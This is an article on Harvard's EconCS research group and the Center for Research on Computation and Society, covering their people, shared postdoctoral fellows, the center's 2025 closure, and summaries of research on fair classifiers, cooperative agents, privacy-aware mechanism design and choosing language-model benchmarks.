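# Harvard's EconCS group and the Center for Research on Computation and Society

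## The two Harvard groups and the closure of CRCS

EconCS is Harvard University's research group on economics and computer science. The Center for Research on Computation and Society (CRCS) was a Harvard research center that, from 2005 to 2025, brought together computer scientists and scholars from other fields to work on computing in the public interest. Both belonged to the Harvard John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS). They also shared people, most visibly Milind Tambe, a computer scientist who is on the EconCS faculty and directed CRCS for its last six years.

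EconCS is an ordinary academic group of professors, the doctoral students they advise, and postdocs. David Parkes, who has taught at Harvard since 2001, founded it, as The Harvard Crimson noted in 2023. An undated page from the group lists five professors (Yiling Chen, Yannai Gonczarowski, Parkes, Ariel Procaccia and Tambe), 31 doctoral students and ten postdocs, but no director or committee.

The group's traditional subject is mechanism design, the design of rules, such as those of an auction or a vote, that give good outcomes when participants act in their own interest. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them.

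In an older description of its work, the Harvard EconCS Group called the conflict between game-theoretic and computational constraints a central challenge. The conflict arises, for example, in auctions of many items at once. A well-known extension of the second-price rule makes honest bidding the best strategy there too, but only if the auctioneer finds the best possible division of the items, which can take impractically long when there are many. If the auctioneer settles for a roughly good division, bidders can gain by lying.

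CRCS had a more formal structure. Its *CRCS Executive Committee* page lists six members, with Tambe as faculty director. Chen, David Alvarez-Melis and Krzysztof Gajos came from computer science, Andrew Davies from evolutionary biology, and Christopher Golden from nutrition and planetary health. At that time, the center had fifteen Harvard professors, five postdoctoral fellows and three associates. It also had three staff, listed on its *Staff* page as program manager, program coordinator and research portfolio manager.

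CRCS's two long-running activities were a fellowship for postdocs and a lunch seminar. The seminar met every two weeks, according to an old call for fellows, and weekly in autumn 2019. By spring 2024 it had become the Social Impact Seminar Series, with four speakers that term.

### Directors and subjects

Six professors directed CRCS in its twenty years. In *CRCS closes after 20 years*, Tambe thanked his five predecessors in what appears to be their order of service: Stuart Shieber, Greg Morrisett, Salil Vadhan, Margo Seltzer and Jim Waldo. Shieber, the founding director, is a computational linguist. Vadhan works on the theory of computation and on privacy, and Seltzer works on computer systems. None of the five is on the EconCS faculty lists from about 2020 onwards, so Tambe appears to be the first director to have belonged to both CRCS and EconCS, though a predecessor may have belonged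 to EconCS before then.

Tambe took over as faculty director of CRCS in August 2019, and the center announced his appointment on 1 September in *Milind Tambe joins CRCS as Faculty Director* (2019). He came from the University of Southern California, where much of his work was on security games. These are models of a defender who has too few patrols to cover every target. The defender randomizes the patrols, setting the probabilities on the assumption that an attacker will study them before choosing where to strike. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service have used the approach, according to Harvard SEAS's *AI expert Milind Tambe joins Harvard University*. Mechanism design also rests on game theory, so Tambe's work is related to the auction research with which the group began.

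The change of director shifted the center's research focus. In a 2016 brochure, CRCS listed eight research areas: crowdsourcing, cybersecurity, privacy and big data, education, markets and networks, healthcare, social computing, and the automation of data analysis. (Social computing covers systems that draw on the work of many people or help them interact; Wikipedia is the usual example.) The center said that scholars had mostly studied how society responded to existing technology, and that it wanted researchers to start from a social need and invent technology to meet it. Its example was cryptographic voting, which allows an election to be completely verified while every ballot stays anonymous.

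Two of those eight areas, markets and social computing, were very close to EconCS's work at the time. The older EconCS description covers "electronic auctions, mechanisms and markets, peer production and social computing".

In a first letter to the CRCS community as director, Tambe announced a narrower focus on public health, conservation, and the questions of fairness that arise in both. Tambe also wrote that researchers should choose projects that could reach real use in the near future, and should go into the field to talk to the people who would use the results. Tambe argued that this need not make the work less technically deep, since hard social problems raise new computational ones.

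CRCS moved away from its older subjects gradually. For the academic year 2020–21, its *2019 Research* page put conservation and public health first, and kept privacy and security, social computing, "economics and computation" and ethics as topics of continuing interest. Its flyer for spring 2024 listed only public health, wildlife conservation and fairness or equity, and its home page lists almost the same three. Economics thus disappeared from the center's short statement of purpose under a director who was on the EconCS faculty.

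EconCS was changing as well. It now describes its field as "artificial intelligence and algorithms for social and economic impact", and says its scope has expanded in recent years to disciplines such as political science and public health. Tambe works on public health, and political science fits Procaccia's work on social choice theory, the study of rules that combine many people's preferences into one decision. EconCS gives no reason for the new wording, so the link to these two arrivals is an inference, though an easy one. The two groups still overlapped, but their common ground shifted from markets and crowds in 2016 to mostly public health by 2024.

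### The professors in both

The strongest formal tie between the two groups is through Tambe, and it grew. Harvard EconCS Group's *People* page from about 2020 lists Tambe among the professors, but not as adviser to any of the 13 doctoral students. On the later list, Tambe advises 11 of the 31, which means that more than a third of the doctoral students in EconCS were then working under the director of CRCS. University web pages are often out of date, so the increase may have been less sudden than the two lists suggest.

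Chen's connection to the center is older than Tambe's. CRCS's 2016 brochure listed Chen among a dozen or fewer professors involved in its research. Harvard CRCS's *Yiling Chen* page later listed Chen under both the executive committee and "Harvard Faculty". The committee seat gave Chen a part in running the center.

Parkes had the weaker connection to CRCS. Harvard CRCS's *David Parkes* page has only one heading, "Harvard Faculty". But he jointly supervised three EconCS doctoral students with professors who directed CRCS at some point: Jeffrey Shneidman (who finished in 2008) and Chaki Ng (2011) with Seltzer, and Victor Shnayder (2016) with Morrisett. Joint supervision is common within a computer science department, and it would probably have happened without the center.

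A table of professors and their affiliations that Harvard SEAS published before mid-2023 lists Procaccia, along with Parkes and Tambe, as affiliated with CRCS. Procaccia had also been a CRCS fellow before he worked at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to Harvard as a professor, according to Harvard SEAS's *Computer scientist and applied physicist join SEAS*.

It is unclear whether Gonczarowski had a connection to CRCS, because the SEAS table has no row for Gonczarowski. According to the Harvard Department of Economics' *Yannai A. Gonczarowski* page, Gonczarowski is the first Harvard professor to hold appointments in both economics and computer science, the two fields that EconCS combines.

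The table lists no center for Chen, although Chen sat on the CRCS executive committee, so a blank is weak evidence that someone had no affiliation. An entry is still good evidence of one.

At least seventeen people in the table have CRCS among their affiliations, and only three of them are EconCS professors (four, if one corrects the entry for Chen). The others include specialists in privacy, programming languages, machine learning and computer architecture. Nearly the whole EconCS faculty had a tie to CRCS, but they made up a minority of its affiliated professors, including its last director.

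### Other Harvard partners

CRCS had close relations with several Harvard bodies besides EconCS. The closest in the early years may have been the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which studies the internet and its law and politics. Shieber, the founding director of CRCS, was also a director there, according to the Berkman Klein Center. CRCS lists Jonathan Zittrain, who directs Berkman Klein, among its people. In an old call for applications, CRCS wrote of "close ties" between the two centers and told candidates that its fellows attended the Berkman fellows' weekly meeting. There is no sign of a similar standing arrangement with EconCS.

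Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science (IQSS) worked with CRCS and Berkman Klein on tools for sharing research data without revealing private information about the people in it. The Harvard Data Science Initiative, which Parkes co-directed from 2017, co-funded at least one fellowship with CRCS. Under Tambe, CRCS focused more on medicine, and in January 2020 it held a workshop on tuberculosis in Mumbai with Harvard's school of public health and the India Research Center.

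### The closure

On 19 May 2025 CRCS published Tambe's letter announcing that it would close at the end of that academic year. Tambe attributed the decision to "School leadership" and wrote that it followed an evaluation of the financial challenges and uncertainties facing SEAS and Harvard. The letter contains no figures for the center's costs or the expected saving, and no criticism of its research. Tambe used much of the letter to thank fellows, staff, partners and donors.

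Parkes, the founder of EconCS, had been dean of SEAS since 15 October 2023, so he led the school when it closed the center, which a fellow EconCS professor directed. He had also been one of the center's affiliated professors. The evidence does not show what part, if any, he played in the decision. Tambe named no individual, and "School leadership" could mean a dean, a group of senior administrators or some longer process.

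SEAS made a second, separate round of cuts that autumn. On 9 October 2025 Parkes told staff by email that the school would lay off employees and restructure several offices. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s School of Engineering and Applied Sciences Lays Off 25% of HUCTW* (2025) reported that the layoffs covered about a quarter of the school's staff in the clerical and technical workers' union, as well as some non-union staff. The Boston Globe, citing an unnamed source, put the total at roughly 40 people.

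In October, Parkes gave three reasons: a higher federal tax on Harvard's endowment income, an expected cut in what federal agencies pay toward the indirect costs of research, and changes in how research funding is allocated. The union replied that administrators had been unable or unwilling to show the numbers behind the decision. Tambe had mentioned none of these reasons in May. However, Parkes's remark that SEAS had faced "significant financial challenges for years" is relevant to the earlier closure. If Parkes is right, the school was already short of money well before the federal government froze much of Harvard's research funding in 2025.

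Tambe named no successor to CRCS, and the center's home page doesn't point to one. It is unclear whether another part of Harvard had taken over the fellowship or the social impact seminar under a new name by late 2026. IQSS, one of the center's former partners, has been in no position to expand. In August 2026 the Faculty of Arts and Sciences made deep cuts there, and about two-thirds of the full-time employees reportedly lost their jobs or were offered modified roles, according to Harvard Magazine's *FAS Overhaul Brings Deep Cuts to Social Sciences, Phillips Brooks House*.

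EconCS continued after CRCS closed. Its structure probably helped, since a school has much less to close in a group of professors with posts in academic departments than in a center with its own staff and fellowships. Foresight Institute's *Ariel Procaccia* page, which includes a talk from 2026, still lists EconCS as an affiliation. The group's research seminar met on Friday afternoons in autumn 2025, in the Allston complex that had housed CRCS. Harvard EconCS Group's *EconCS Seminars* page has fourteen entries for that term, compared with thirteen for the autumn before the center closed.

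## Fellows who belonged to both groups

A CRCS fellow worked with a host, a Harvard professor who shared the fellow's interests. If the host was an EconCS professor, the fellow could also join EconCS as a postdoc, and for about ten years this was a common way into the group.

CRCS set out the terms of its postdoctoral fellowship for the last time in *2025-2026 Postdoctoral Fellowships*, a call for applications due by 2 December 2024. The center wanted computer scientists who had already tried to connect their research with social issues. Applicants named up to three professors they wanted to work with. Fellows stayed for up to two years, and each had to organize the center's seminar for one semester. Affiliated professors could also hire from the same applicants for their own labs, on terms that depended on their funding, so a researcher could come to Harvard through the CRCS search without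 holding an ordinary CRCS fellowship.

The center closed before the 2025–26 academic year began. It is unclear whether Harvard appointed anyone from that last search.

### People on both lists

The older EconCS staff page, from about 2020, lists 27 current and former postdocs but not who funded them. The best evidence on funding is Parkes's CV (2025), which lists his postdocs with their dates, joint hosts and next jobs. He marks 13 of them as CRCS fellows, and all 13 are on the EconCS page.

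The center's announcements confirm one of these names and add another. Harvard CRCS's *CRCS welcomes new 2013-2014 Fellows and Visiting Scholars* (2013) lists Reshef Meir among the new fellows, and its *CRCS Welcomes New Fellows* (2014) includes Rafael Frongillo, who is on the EconCS page but not in Parkes's CV. Counting him, at least 14 of the 27 EconCS postdocs were CRCS fellows. The subjects in the table come from the fellows' descriptions of their research or from the titles of papers they wrote with Parkes.

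| Fellow | Years at Harvard | Host | Subject | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariel Procaccia | 2009–11 | Parkes | Fair division | Carnegie Mellon |
| Ian Kash | 2009–11 | Parkes | Auctions of radio spectrum | Microsoft Research |
| Lirong Xia | 2011–13 | Parkes | Voting | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute |
| Tanmoy Chakraborty | 2011–13 | Parkes | Not known | Facebook |
| Reshef Meir | 2013–15 | Parkes | Voting, road tolls | Technion |
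| Rafael Frongillo | From 2014 | Not known | Rewards for honest reports | University of Colorado Boulder |
| Lior Seeman | 2015–16 | Parkes, Yaron Singer | Not known | Uber |
| Fei Fang | 2016–17 | Parkes | Prices for shared rides | Carnegie Mellon |
| Nisarg Shah | 2016–17 | Parkes | Rewards for honest reports | University of Toronto |
| Goran Radanovic | 2016–19 | Parkes | Fairness, helpful AI agents | Max Planck Institute for Software Systems |
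| Nir Rosenfeld | 2017–20 | Parkes, Singer | Machine learning for human use | Technion |
| Berk Ustun | 2017–20 | Parkes, Flavio Calmon | Fair and interpretable models | University of California, San Diego |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner | 2018–20 | Parkes, Sam Gershman, Fiery Cushman | Social intelligence | Common Sense Machines (co-founder) |
| Sarah Keren | 2018–21 | Parkes, Barbara Grosz, Jeffrey Rosenschein | Cooperation between agents | Technion |

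Nine of the 14 fellows went straight to assistant professorships, three of them at the Technion in Israel. Four stayed at Harvard for nearly three years, which exceeds the two-year limit in the last call for applications, so either the limit had been looser before or other money paid for part of their time.

Procaccia held his fellowship from September 2009 to July 2011, alongside a Rothschild fellowship, according to his entry. During that time, he worked with Chen and Parkes on "cake cutting", the problem of dividing a good fairly among people who value its parts differently. He later hosted a CRCS fellow as a Harvard professor.

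Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Edith Law, Babis Tsourakakis and Georgios Zervas were also EconCS postdocs, but it is unclear whether any of them held a CRCS fellowship.

According to the CV, 13 of the 18 postdocs who started with Parkes between 2009 and 2018 were CRCS fellows, but none of the 15 who started from August 2019 onwards were. That month, Tambe became the first EconCS professor to direct the center, and its new focus may explain the change. Parkes may also have needed the center's fellowships less, because from 2019 he had a grant of almost $2 million from the US defense research agency DARPA for work on mechanism design.

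Many of the shared fellows took part in the daily work of EconCS. Six of them (Procaccia, Shah, Radanovic, Rosenfeld, Kleiman-Weiner and Keren) supervised undergraduate theses with Parkes. Co-supervision is better evidence of membership than a name on a web page, since the professor and postdoc have to meet and agree on the student's work. One thesis that Rosenfeld co-supervised, on detecting misinformation on social networks without reading the content, won two Harvard prizes.

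### What the lists miss

The staff pages are undated and incomplete. The older EconCS page lists Rosenfeld as a former postdoc and Ustun as a current one, although by Parkes's dates Rosenfeld left a month after Ustun. Harvard CRCS's *Berk Ustun* page lists only his next post, with no dates or host. The center's website lists 34 alumni, which seems low for twenty years, since its 2019 research page alone describes eleven researchers.

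Four of those eleven are on the EconCS lists: Keren, Kleiman-Weiner, Rosenfeld and Ustun. Andrew Perrault and Shahin Jabbari are not, although both worked at CRCS on poaching or public health, subjects close to Tambe's. The older EconCS page had probably not been updated to reflect Tambe's arrival, so their absence is weak evidence that they had no connection to EconCS.

The later EconCS list includes Finocchiaro, a postdoc specializing in machine learning theory and algorithmic economics. She was a CRCS affiliate rather than a fellow. Chen hosted her, and the US National Science Foundation funded her fellowship. Her doctoral supervisor in Colorado, Frongillo, had come to CRCS as a fellow in 2014.

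### The last cohort

The center had five fellows in its final year, according to Harvard CRCS's *Postdoctoral Fellows* page. Serena Wang, hosted by Procaccia, was the only one with an EconCS host. She studies the long-term social effects of machine learning and the incentives of the people involved. She has since become an assistant professor at the University of British Columbia, according to the *Serena Wang* page of Amii, a Canadian AI institute.

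Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist known for her work on privacy and fairness, hosted two of the other fellows, Lunjia Hu and Juan Perdomo. Hu worked on the theory of trustworthy machine learning and was due to move to Northeastern University in autumn 2025. Perdomo studies what happens when predictions about people change how institutions treat them. He went on to MIT and then became an assistant professor at New York University, according to NYU's *Juan C. Perdomo* page.

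Priyanka Nanayakkara works on differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's data barely changes the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. She designs visual tools that help people understand how much privacy they give up. Vadhan, the former CRCS director, hosted her, and NYU's *Colloquium Details* page lists Martin Wattenberg as co-host. Harvard SEAS reported that in 2025 she led a study that guided the design of a public registry of differential privacy systems in use. Susan Murphy hosted the fifth fellow, Bhanu Teja Gullapalli, who developed algorithms for health programs on mobile devices.

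Only Gullapalli's work was clearly about health, and none of the five described work on conservation, so the director's priorities evidently did not decide who became a fellow. The center's work still included privacy in its last year, although the center had dropped the subject from its short statement of purpose.

### Fair classifiers that harm no group

Fellows on both lists had access to both groups, but the fellowship didn't necessarily cause any particular piece of research. Parkes hosted Ustun for three years, for example, but Ustun might have done the same work on another grant. Still, his best-documented project with Parkes shows how ideas from economics entered research on a social problem.

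*Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) asked how a predictive model should use traits such as sex and ethnicity. Yang Liu had also been an EconCS postdoc, so all three authors came from the group. Much research on fair machine learning aims at parity, where a model treats or serves every group equally. The authors accepted this aim for hiring and sentencing, but argued that in medicine the duty is to give each group the most accurate model possible without harming any group.

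They illustrated the difference with two invented groups, 604 people in A and 600 in B, in which the same features predict opposite outcomes. A single "pooled" model that ignores group membership fits the slightly larger group, so it is wrong for 33% of A and 67% of B. Forcing equal accuracy makes the model wrong for half of each group, which helps B only by hurting A. With a separate model for each group, the error rate is 33% in both.

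Separate models can do harm too, because a model with few examples to learn from may be poor. The authors therefore set two conditions:

- **Rationality:** each group's model must be at least as accurate for that group as the pooled model.
- **Envy-freeness:** each group's model must be at least as accurate for that group as the model of any other group.

Both conditions apply to errors on new cases, not on the training data. Envy-freeness is a standard idea in fair division, which Parkes had studied with Procaccia. The conditions also have something in common with a truthful mechanism, in which no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences. If both hold, most people in each group would choose to report their group honestly rather than withhold it or claim to belong to another.

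The method starts from the pooled model and splits the data by one trait at a time, for example by sex and then, among men only, by age. It trains a new model for each part after each split, and picks the split with the lowest estimated risk of breaking either condition. It then checks each stage of the tree on held-out data and discards any stage with statistically significant evidence that some group would do better with another model. In the main experiments, the researchers then chose the remaining stage with the lowest error for the worst-served group.

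The models were linear, and the authors used an optimizer to find the one with the fewest mistakes on each part of the training data. Most training methods minimize a smoother measure of error because it is easier to compute. Minimizing mistakes directly ensures that no other linear model makes fewer mistakes on a group's training data than the group's own model. This is harder to guarantee for new cases. The number of examples that the authors' proof requires rises with the inverse square of the model's advantage, so halving the advantage quadruples the number of people needed.

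Ustun and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, each with 3,016 to 62,916 records and four to twelve groups. One covered income, two medical diagnosis (sleep apnea and lung cancer), and two rearrest. The full method had no significant violations of either condition on the test data. Five alternatives, including separate logistic regressions and an earlier preference-based method, each had four to seven violations across the five datasets. The largest accuracy gain for any group over the pooled model ranged from 2.2 percentage points on one rearrest dataset to 30.8 on sleep apnea.

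The absence of violations does not rule out harm, because a violation counted only if it was significant at the 10% level, and real harm to a small group can easily fail that test. The method was also not always the most accurate. On the dataset with the 2.2-point gain, two alternatives that split people by a single trait had largest gains of 7.7 and 9.0 points, also with no violations. Avoiding harm did not make groups more equal on the income and lung cancer data, where the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups widened.

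After the fellowship, Ustun and Parkes continued to work together, co-supervising Jamelle Watson-Daniels, an EconCS doctoral student who finished in 2024. Other researchers have since taken up the 2019 idea, which requires data on sensitive traits that many organizations do not have or are not allowed to use. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025), a project with funding from Ohio State University and the National Science Foundation, removes that requirement. Its method finds the groups itself and trains a model for each, so that every group prefers its own model. In the experiments, it was fairer and more accurate than methods that used the sensitive data.

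### Too Many Cooks

The link between the fellowship and the research is firmer for Kleiman-Weiner, who held a joint fellowship from CRCS and the Harvard Data Science Initiative. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu et al., 2020) lists both organizations among its six funders. Rose Wang and Sarah Wu, then at MIT, were the lead authors, and the other four authors included Parkes and Kleiman-Weiner.

The researchers studied how agents can work together without communicating or training together beforehand. They built simple grid kitchens, based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which two or three software agents had to prepare a dish such as a salad. Sometimes the agents did best by splitting up, with one chopping the tomato and another the lettuce. In other kitchens a counter separated them, so they had to pass food across it. They also had to stay out of each other's way.

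The authors' method, Bayesian Delegation, has each agent keep a list of every possible division of the work. With two agents and two tasks there are four: two in which the agents split the tasks, and two in which they share one. The agent updates the probability of each division by Bayes' rule:

P(division | actions so far) ∝ P(division) × P(actions so far | division)

The starting probability, P(division), is higher for divisions whose tasks take less time. The agent calculates the last term from how useful each observed action would have been for the task in question. If a cook walks toward the tomatoes, divisions in which that cook handles the tomatoes become more likely. The calculation allows for mistakes, so one odd move does not rule a division out.

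The agent then acts on the most likely division. If it has a task to itself, it predicts the others' movements and plans around them. If it shares a task, it plans as if one planner controlled everyone on that task, then carries out its own part.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with four simpler agents on three recipes in three kitchens. They ran each combination 20 times, with a limit of 100 time steps per run. The table shows the average number of steps when all the agents in a kitchen were of the same type.

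| Type of agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same starting probabilities, no updating | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Updating from equal starting probabilities | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Never shares a task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Ignores what others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two agents, most of the benefit came from sensible starting probabilities, since updating saved only about two steps. With three agents, updating saved about seven, probably because plans could clash in more ways. The method's lead was much smaller when different types of agent were paired. In those pairings, the method averaged 48.3 steps, against 48.8 for the agent that updated from equal probabilities.

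To compare the method with human judgment, the study had 45 people watch six scenes of two agents at work and rate, as each scene unfolded, how likely it was that each agent was doing a given task. Bayesian Delegation matched their ratings better than any of the four alternatives did. This is evidence that the method infers intentions somewhat as people do, but not that it cooperates well with people, since the participants never played with the agents.

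The setting was also easier than most real ones because every agent could see the whole kitchen and knew in advance which tasks made up each recipe. The authors acknowledged that an agent could not tell when it had finished its own part of a shared task, and that larger teams would probably need rules or hierarchies as well.

The paper won a prize at the 2020 conference of the Cognitive Science Society and the best paper award at a workshop on cooperative AI that year. A journal version followed in 2021. Parkes had a second paper at the same workshop, written with Radanovic, another of the shared fellows, and Paul Tylkin, an EconCS doctoral student. It was about training agents to be helpful in two-player Atari games.

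## Joint theory on privacy, incentives and AI benchmarks

*Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2012) is the clearest case of theory that came from both EconCS and CRCS. Yiling Chen, Stephen Chong, Ian Kash, Tal Moran and Salil Vadhan wrote that a series of discussions at the center, called "Data Marketplace", had inspired the paper. All five were at CRCS when they began it, and Kash was one of the shared fellows. Parkes and Procaccia also joined the discussions, so three of the five current EconCS professors had some part in them.

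The paper, which first appeared in 2011, is about people who care what a decision reveals about them. If a city asks residents where to build a hospital, someone with an illness may want it nearby but not want the neighbors to guess why. Standard mechanism design leaves out this desire for privacy, so it may wrongly predict that people will answer honestly.

### Why two guarantees were not enough

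Majority voting between two candidates is truthful, meaning you can't gain by misreporting your preference, whatever the others report. Switching your vote to the candidate you like less either changes nothing or elects that candidate.

Differential privacy has an exact definition, which only makes sense for mechanisms that involve some chance. A mechanism is differentially private at level ε if, for every result and any two reports that a person might make,

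P(result | first report) ≤ e^ε × P(result | second report)

while everyone else's reports stay the same. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so one person could raise the probability of a result from 50% to about 55%, but no further. A smaller ε gives more privacy and usually requires more noise.

In 2007 Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar showed that a differentially private mechanism is automatically almost truthful, because each person has so little influence on the outcome that lying can gain them very little. For the same reason, they have little incentive to be honest. David Xiao later built mechanisms that were both exactly truthful and differentially private, but pointed out that even this might not be enough. Exact truthfulness means only that people can't gain by lying, and they may do just as well by lying as by telling the truth. Since differential privacy still leaks a little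 information, someone who dislikes even that small leak may prefer to lie.

Chen and colleagues responded by including privacy in what each person is trying to maximize:

U = U_out + U_priv

U_out is how much the person values the result, and U_priv is how much they mind, or like, what the result reveals about them. U_priv can depend on the mechanism and on other people's reports, but not on the person's own report. The reasoning is that observers see only the result and draw conclusions from it based on how they believe the person behaves.

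The main assumption about U_priv is that its size for any result is at most F(x). Here x is the largest ratio between the probabilities of that result under any two reports the person could have made, and F(x) shrinks to zero as x approaches 1. So a person loses little privacy from a result that was about equally likely whatever they reported. F can differ from person to person.

### An election with a noisy count

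The simplest of the paper's three mechanisms is an election between candidates A and B:

1. Subtract B's votes from A's to get the margin.
2. Draw a random whole number r, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|r|), so that zero is the most likely value.
3. Elect A if the margin is at least r, and otherwise B. Announce the winner but not the count.

Suppose there are ten voters and ε is 0.1. One voter prefers A, and the other nine split five to four in A's favor. An honest vote makes the margin 2, while a vote for B makes it 0. The choice matters only if r is 1 or 2, which happens about 8.6% of the time.

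For any other r, the same candidate wins whether the voter is honest or lies. The result also reveals the same information, so the voter is indifferent.

If r is 1 or 2, A wins when the voter is honest and B wins when the voter lies. Suppose the voter prefers A's victory to B's by 1 unit, and U_priv always stays between -0.4 and 0.4 units. In the worst case, the voter loses 0.4 units of privacy utility if A wins and gains 0.4 if B wins. Lying then gains 0.8 units on privacy but loses 1 on the result, so honesty is still better. If the limit were 0.6, lying could be better, and the designer would need a smaller ε.

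In general, the paper's theorem requires the value of the preferred candidate's victory to be at least 2F(e^ε). This seems to contain a small error, because a switched vote moves the margin by two, so with this noise the probabilities can change by a factor of e^(2ε), not e^ε. Halving ε in the noise fixes the error without affecting the rest of the argument.

The same reasoning works in a lopsided election. If 100 other voters split 80 to 20 for A, one vote changes the result only about once in 4,200 draws, so the expected benefit of honesty is tiny. But the privacy gain from lying also arises only when the vote changes the result, so honesty remains the better choice.

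Because of the noise, the less popular candidate sometimes wins. In the ten-voter election, B would win 39% of the time despite trailing by six votes to four. This matters less in larger elections. On average, the noise reduces the number of voters who get their preferred candidate by less than 1/ε, which is ten people at ε = 0.1, whether a hundred people vote or a million.

The paper applies similar reasoning to choosing a location, such as a bus stop on a highway, and to group decisions with payments. Payments are harder because the amount one person owes reveals something about the others. The solution is to publish payment information only for options that came close to winning. The guarantee is weaker in this case, since honesty is best on average but not for every draw of the noise.

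### Assumptions and a rival model

The proof shows that, if ε is small enough, honesty is the best strategy for anyone whose utility has the assumed form. Real voters may not have such utilities, and the authors ran no experiment. To choose ε, a designer would also have to know roughly how much people care about privacy compared with the result. The theorem doesn't cover voters who don't care who wins, since they lose nothing by lying and may do so to protect their privacy. Everyone must also trust whoever counts the votes.

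Chen and colleagues discussed several weaknesses in their own work. One is that a small change in what others believe can have a large effect, for example if a job applicant drops one place in a ranking and misses out. Their partial answer was that applicants rarely know where the cutoff is, so to them a one-place drop looks like a small change in the odds.

The model also leaves out what other people's votes reveal. If everyone knows that a precinct always votes unanimously, the result will probably reveal how each resident voted, despite the noise. The model doesn't cover people who care about their self-image rather than what others believe.

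In *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2018) developed a rival model that they first circulated in 2011. They assumed only that a person's overall privacy cost is at most v × ε, where v is how much that person values privacy. They also treated v as private information, since people with something to hide may value privacy more.

Their introductory example is a publisher's poll on which of its magazines is most popular. Each person secretly receives a copy of the magazine they name, so anyone who lies gets the wrong one. If that makes them worse off by 1 unit and their v is 5, honesty is best at any ε below 0.2. The publisher can set a limit on v and ignore answers from anyone whose v is above it. These people may still lie, but differential privacy protects them too.

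This model assumes less about people, so it should fit more of them. However, its limit on the privacy cost doesn't shrink when a vote is unlikely to matter, so it can't guarantee honesty in a lopsided election without an extra reward such as the free magazine. Chen and colleagues needed no such reward, which makes their model a better fit for ordinary elections. Nissim and colleagues considered both approaches well motivated. They thought their own might lead to more robust mechanisms, and Chen and colleagues' to a wider range.

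### The Privacy Tools Project

The center's interest in privacy also led to a much larger practical project, a joint effort with Berkman Klein and IQSS to build tools for sharing research data. Vadhan (2017), in *The Privacy Tools Project*, traced its origins to privacy seminars that CRCS postdocs organized. CRCS and Berkman Klein then formed a working group on data privacy, and Berkman Klein and IQSS tried to anonymize a Facebook dataset. Several grant proposals failed. Google made a small gift, possibly the same one that supported the 2012 paper, and the team eventually won a large National Science Foundation (NSF) grant with a proposal written in 2012. The Privacy Tools Project credits CRCS with having "incubated" it.

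The main target was Dataverse, the IQSS repository for social science data, which held about 75,000 datasets at Harvard by 2017. The team worked on three tools:

- **DataTags** interviews researchers about a dataset and helps them work out how to store, share and use it.
- **Robot Lawyers** drafts licenses and data-use agreements automatically.
- **PSI** provides statistics about a restricted dataset with differential privacy.

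Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan (2014) listed CRCS as their address in *Privacy Games*, and an NSF grant for the project's research supported two of them. They studied a company that tries to learn a customer's secret by offering a choice of two coupons. In their example, a car insurer offers a coupon for eyewear or for a car race, then raises the premium of anyone who seems to have bad eyesight or a taste for speed.

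The paper compares three rules for what the customer later pays. Under the first, the payment depends on how accurate the company's estimated probabilities are, and customers choose partly at random if the rule treats both secrets alike. Under the second, the company earns a fixed sum for a correct guess. If customers value the coupons to varying degrees, those who value them little always lie and the rest are always honest. Under the third, the company can also decline to guess, and both types of customer choose partly at random only under particular conditions.

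Behavior thus depended heavily on the exact loss that exposure would cause, and none of the games fully produced the behavior that earlier models had derived from differential privacy. This is less of a problem for the election theorem, because it needs only an upper limit on that loss.

EconCS probably had only a small part in the Privacy Tools Project as a whole. Chen is an author of two of the more than 40 entries on the project's *Student & Postdoc Publications* page. Most of the others are about the theory of privacy and don't deal with incentives.

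Turning the theory into software took longer than the team had hoped. Vadhan joked that the original plan had been to solve the biggest open problem in differential privacy, have summer interns implement the solution, and declare data sharing solved. But methods that looked good in theory often performed differently in practice, and turning a prototype into reliable software took a long time.

It is unclear whether PSI ever came into regular use on Dataverse. Its successor is OpenDP, an open-source library of differential privacy software, which Vadhan started with a grant described on the Sloan Foundation's *Harvard University* page. In 2026 OpenDP still described the library as a work in progress, though people could already build some applications with it. According to OpenDP's *News & Events* page, the team has also taken over Tumult Labs' software and added features for users of research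 data repositories, the original project's intended audience. OpenDP's public registry of differential privacy systems covers Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office, as Harvard SEAS reported, but the organizations supply their own entries.

### Choosing benchmarks like a committee

In the center's last year, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) used social choice theory in *Metritocracy* to choose a small set of tests for language models. This work has a weaker link to CRCS. Serena Wang, one of the four authors, was the CRCS fellow whom Procaccia hosted, but the center isn't among the paper's listed funders.

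Running every test on every model is expensive. BIG-bench, a well-known collection of tests, has more than 200 tasks in its standard format, and its developers also offer a "lite" version with 24. People who choose such subsets usually want them to be representative but rarely define what "representative" means.

The authors treated each test, or "metric", as a voter who ranks the models from best to worst. The problem then resembles electing a committee that reflects the whole electorate, except that the voters are also the candidates. Their first definition, positional representation, protects models from being under-represented. For a chosen group size g and every rank r:

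chosen metrics with the model in their top r ≥ (all metrics with the model in their top r) ÷ g, rounded down

With 100 metrics and a group size of 10, a model that ranks first on 23 metrics must rank first on at least two of the chosen ones. If it ranks in the top two on 76 metrics, it must do so on at least seven of the chosen ones. A larger group size allows a smaller subset but represents the full set of metrics more coarsely.

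This rule sets no upper limit, so a model that does well on only ten of the 100 metrics could do well on every chosen metric. The second definition, positional proportionality, prevents this. For every model and every rank r, the share of chosen metrics that put the model in their top r must differ from the share in the full set by at most ε, an allowed error unrelated to privacy. If 20 of 100 metrics rank a model first and ε is 0.04, between 16% and 24% of the chosen metrics must rank it first.

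Proportionality also approximately preserves overall scores. Many leaderboards could use a rule that gives each model points according to its rank on each metric, from 1 for first place down to 0 for last. Each model's average score on the subset is then within ε of its average on the full set. Two models whose scores are closer than 2ε could still swap places.

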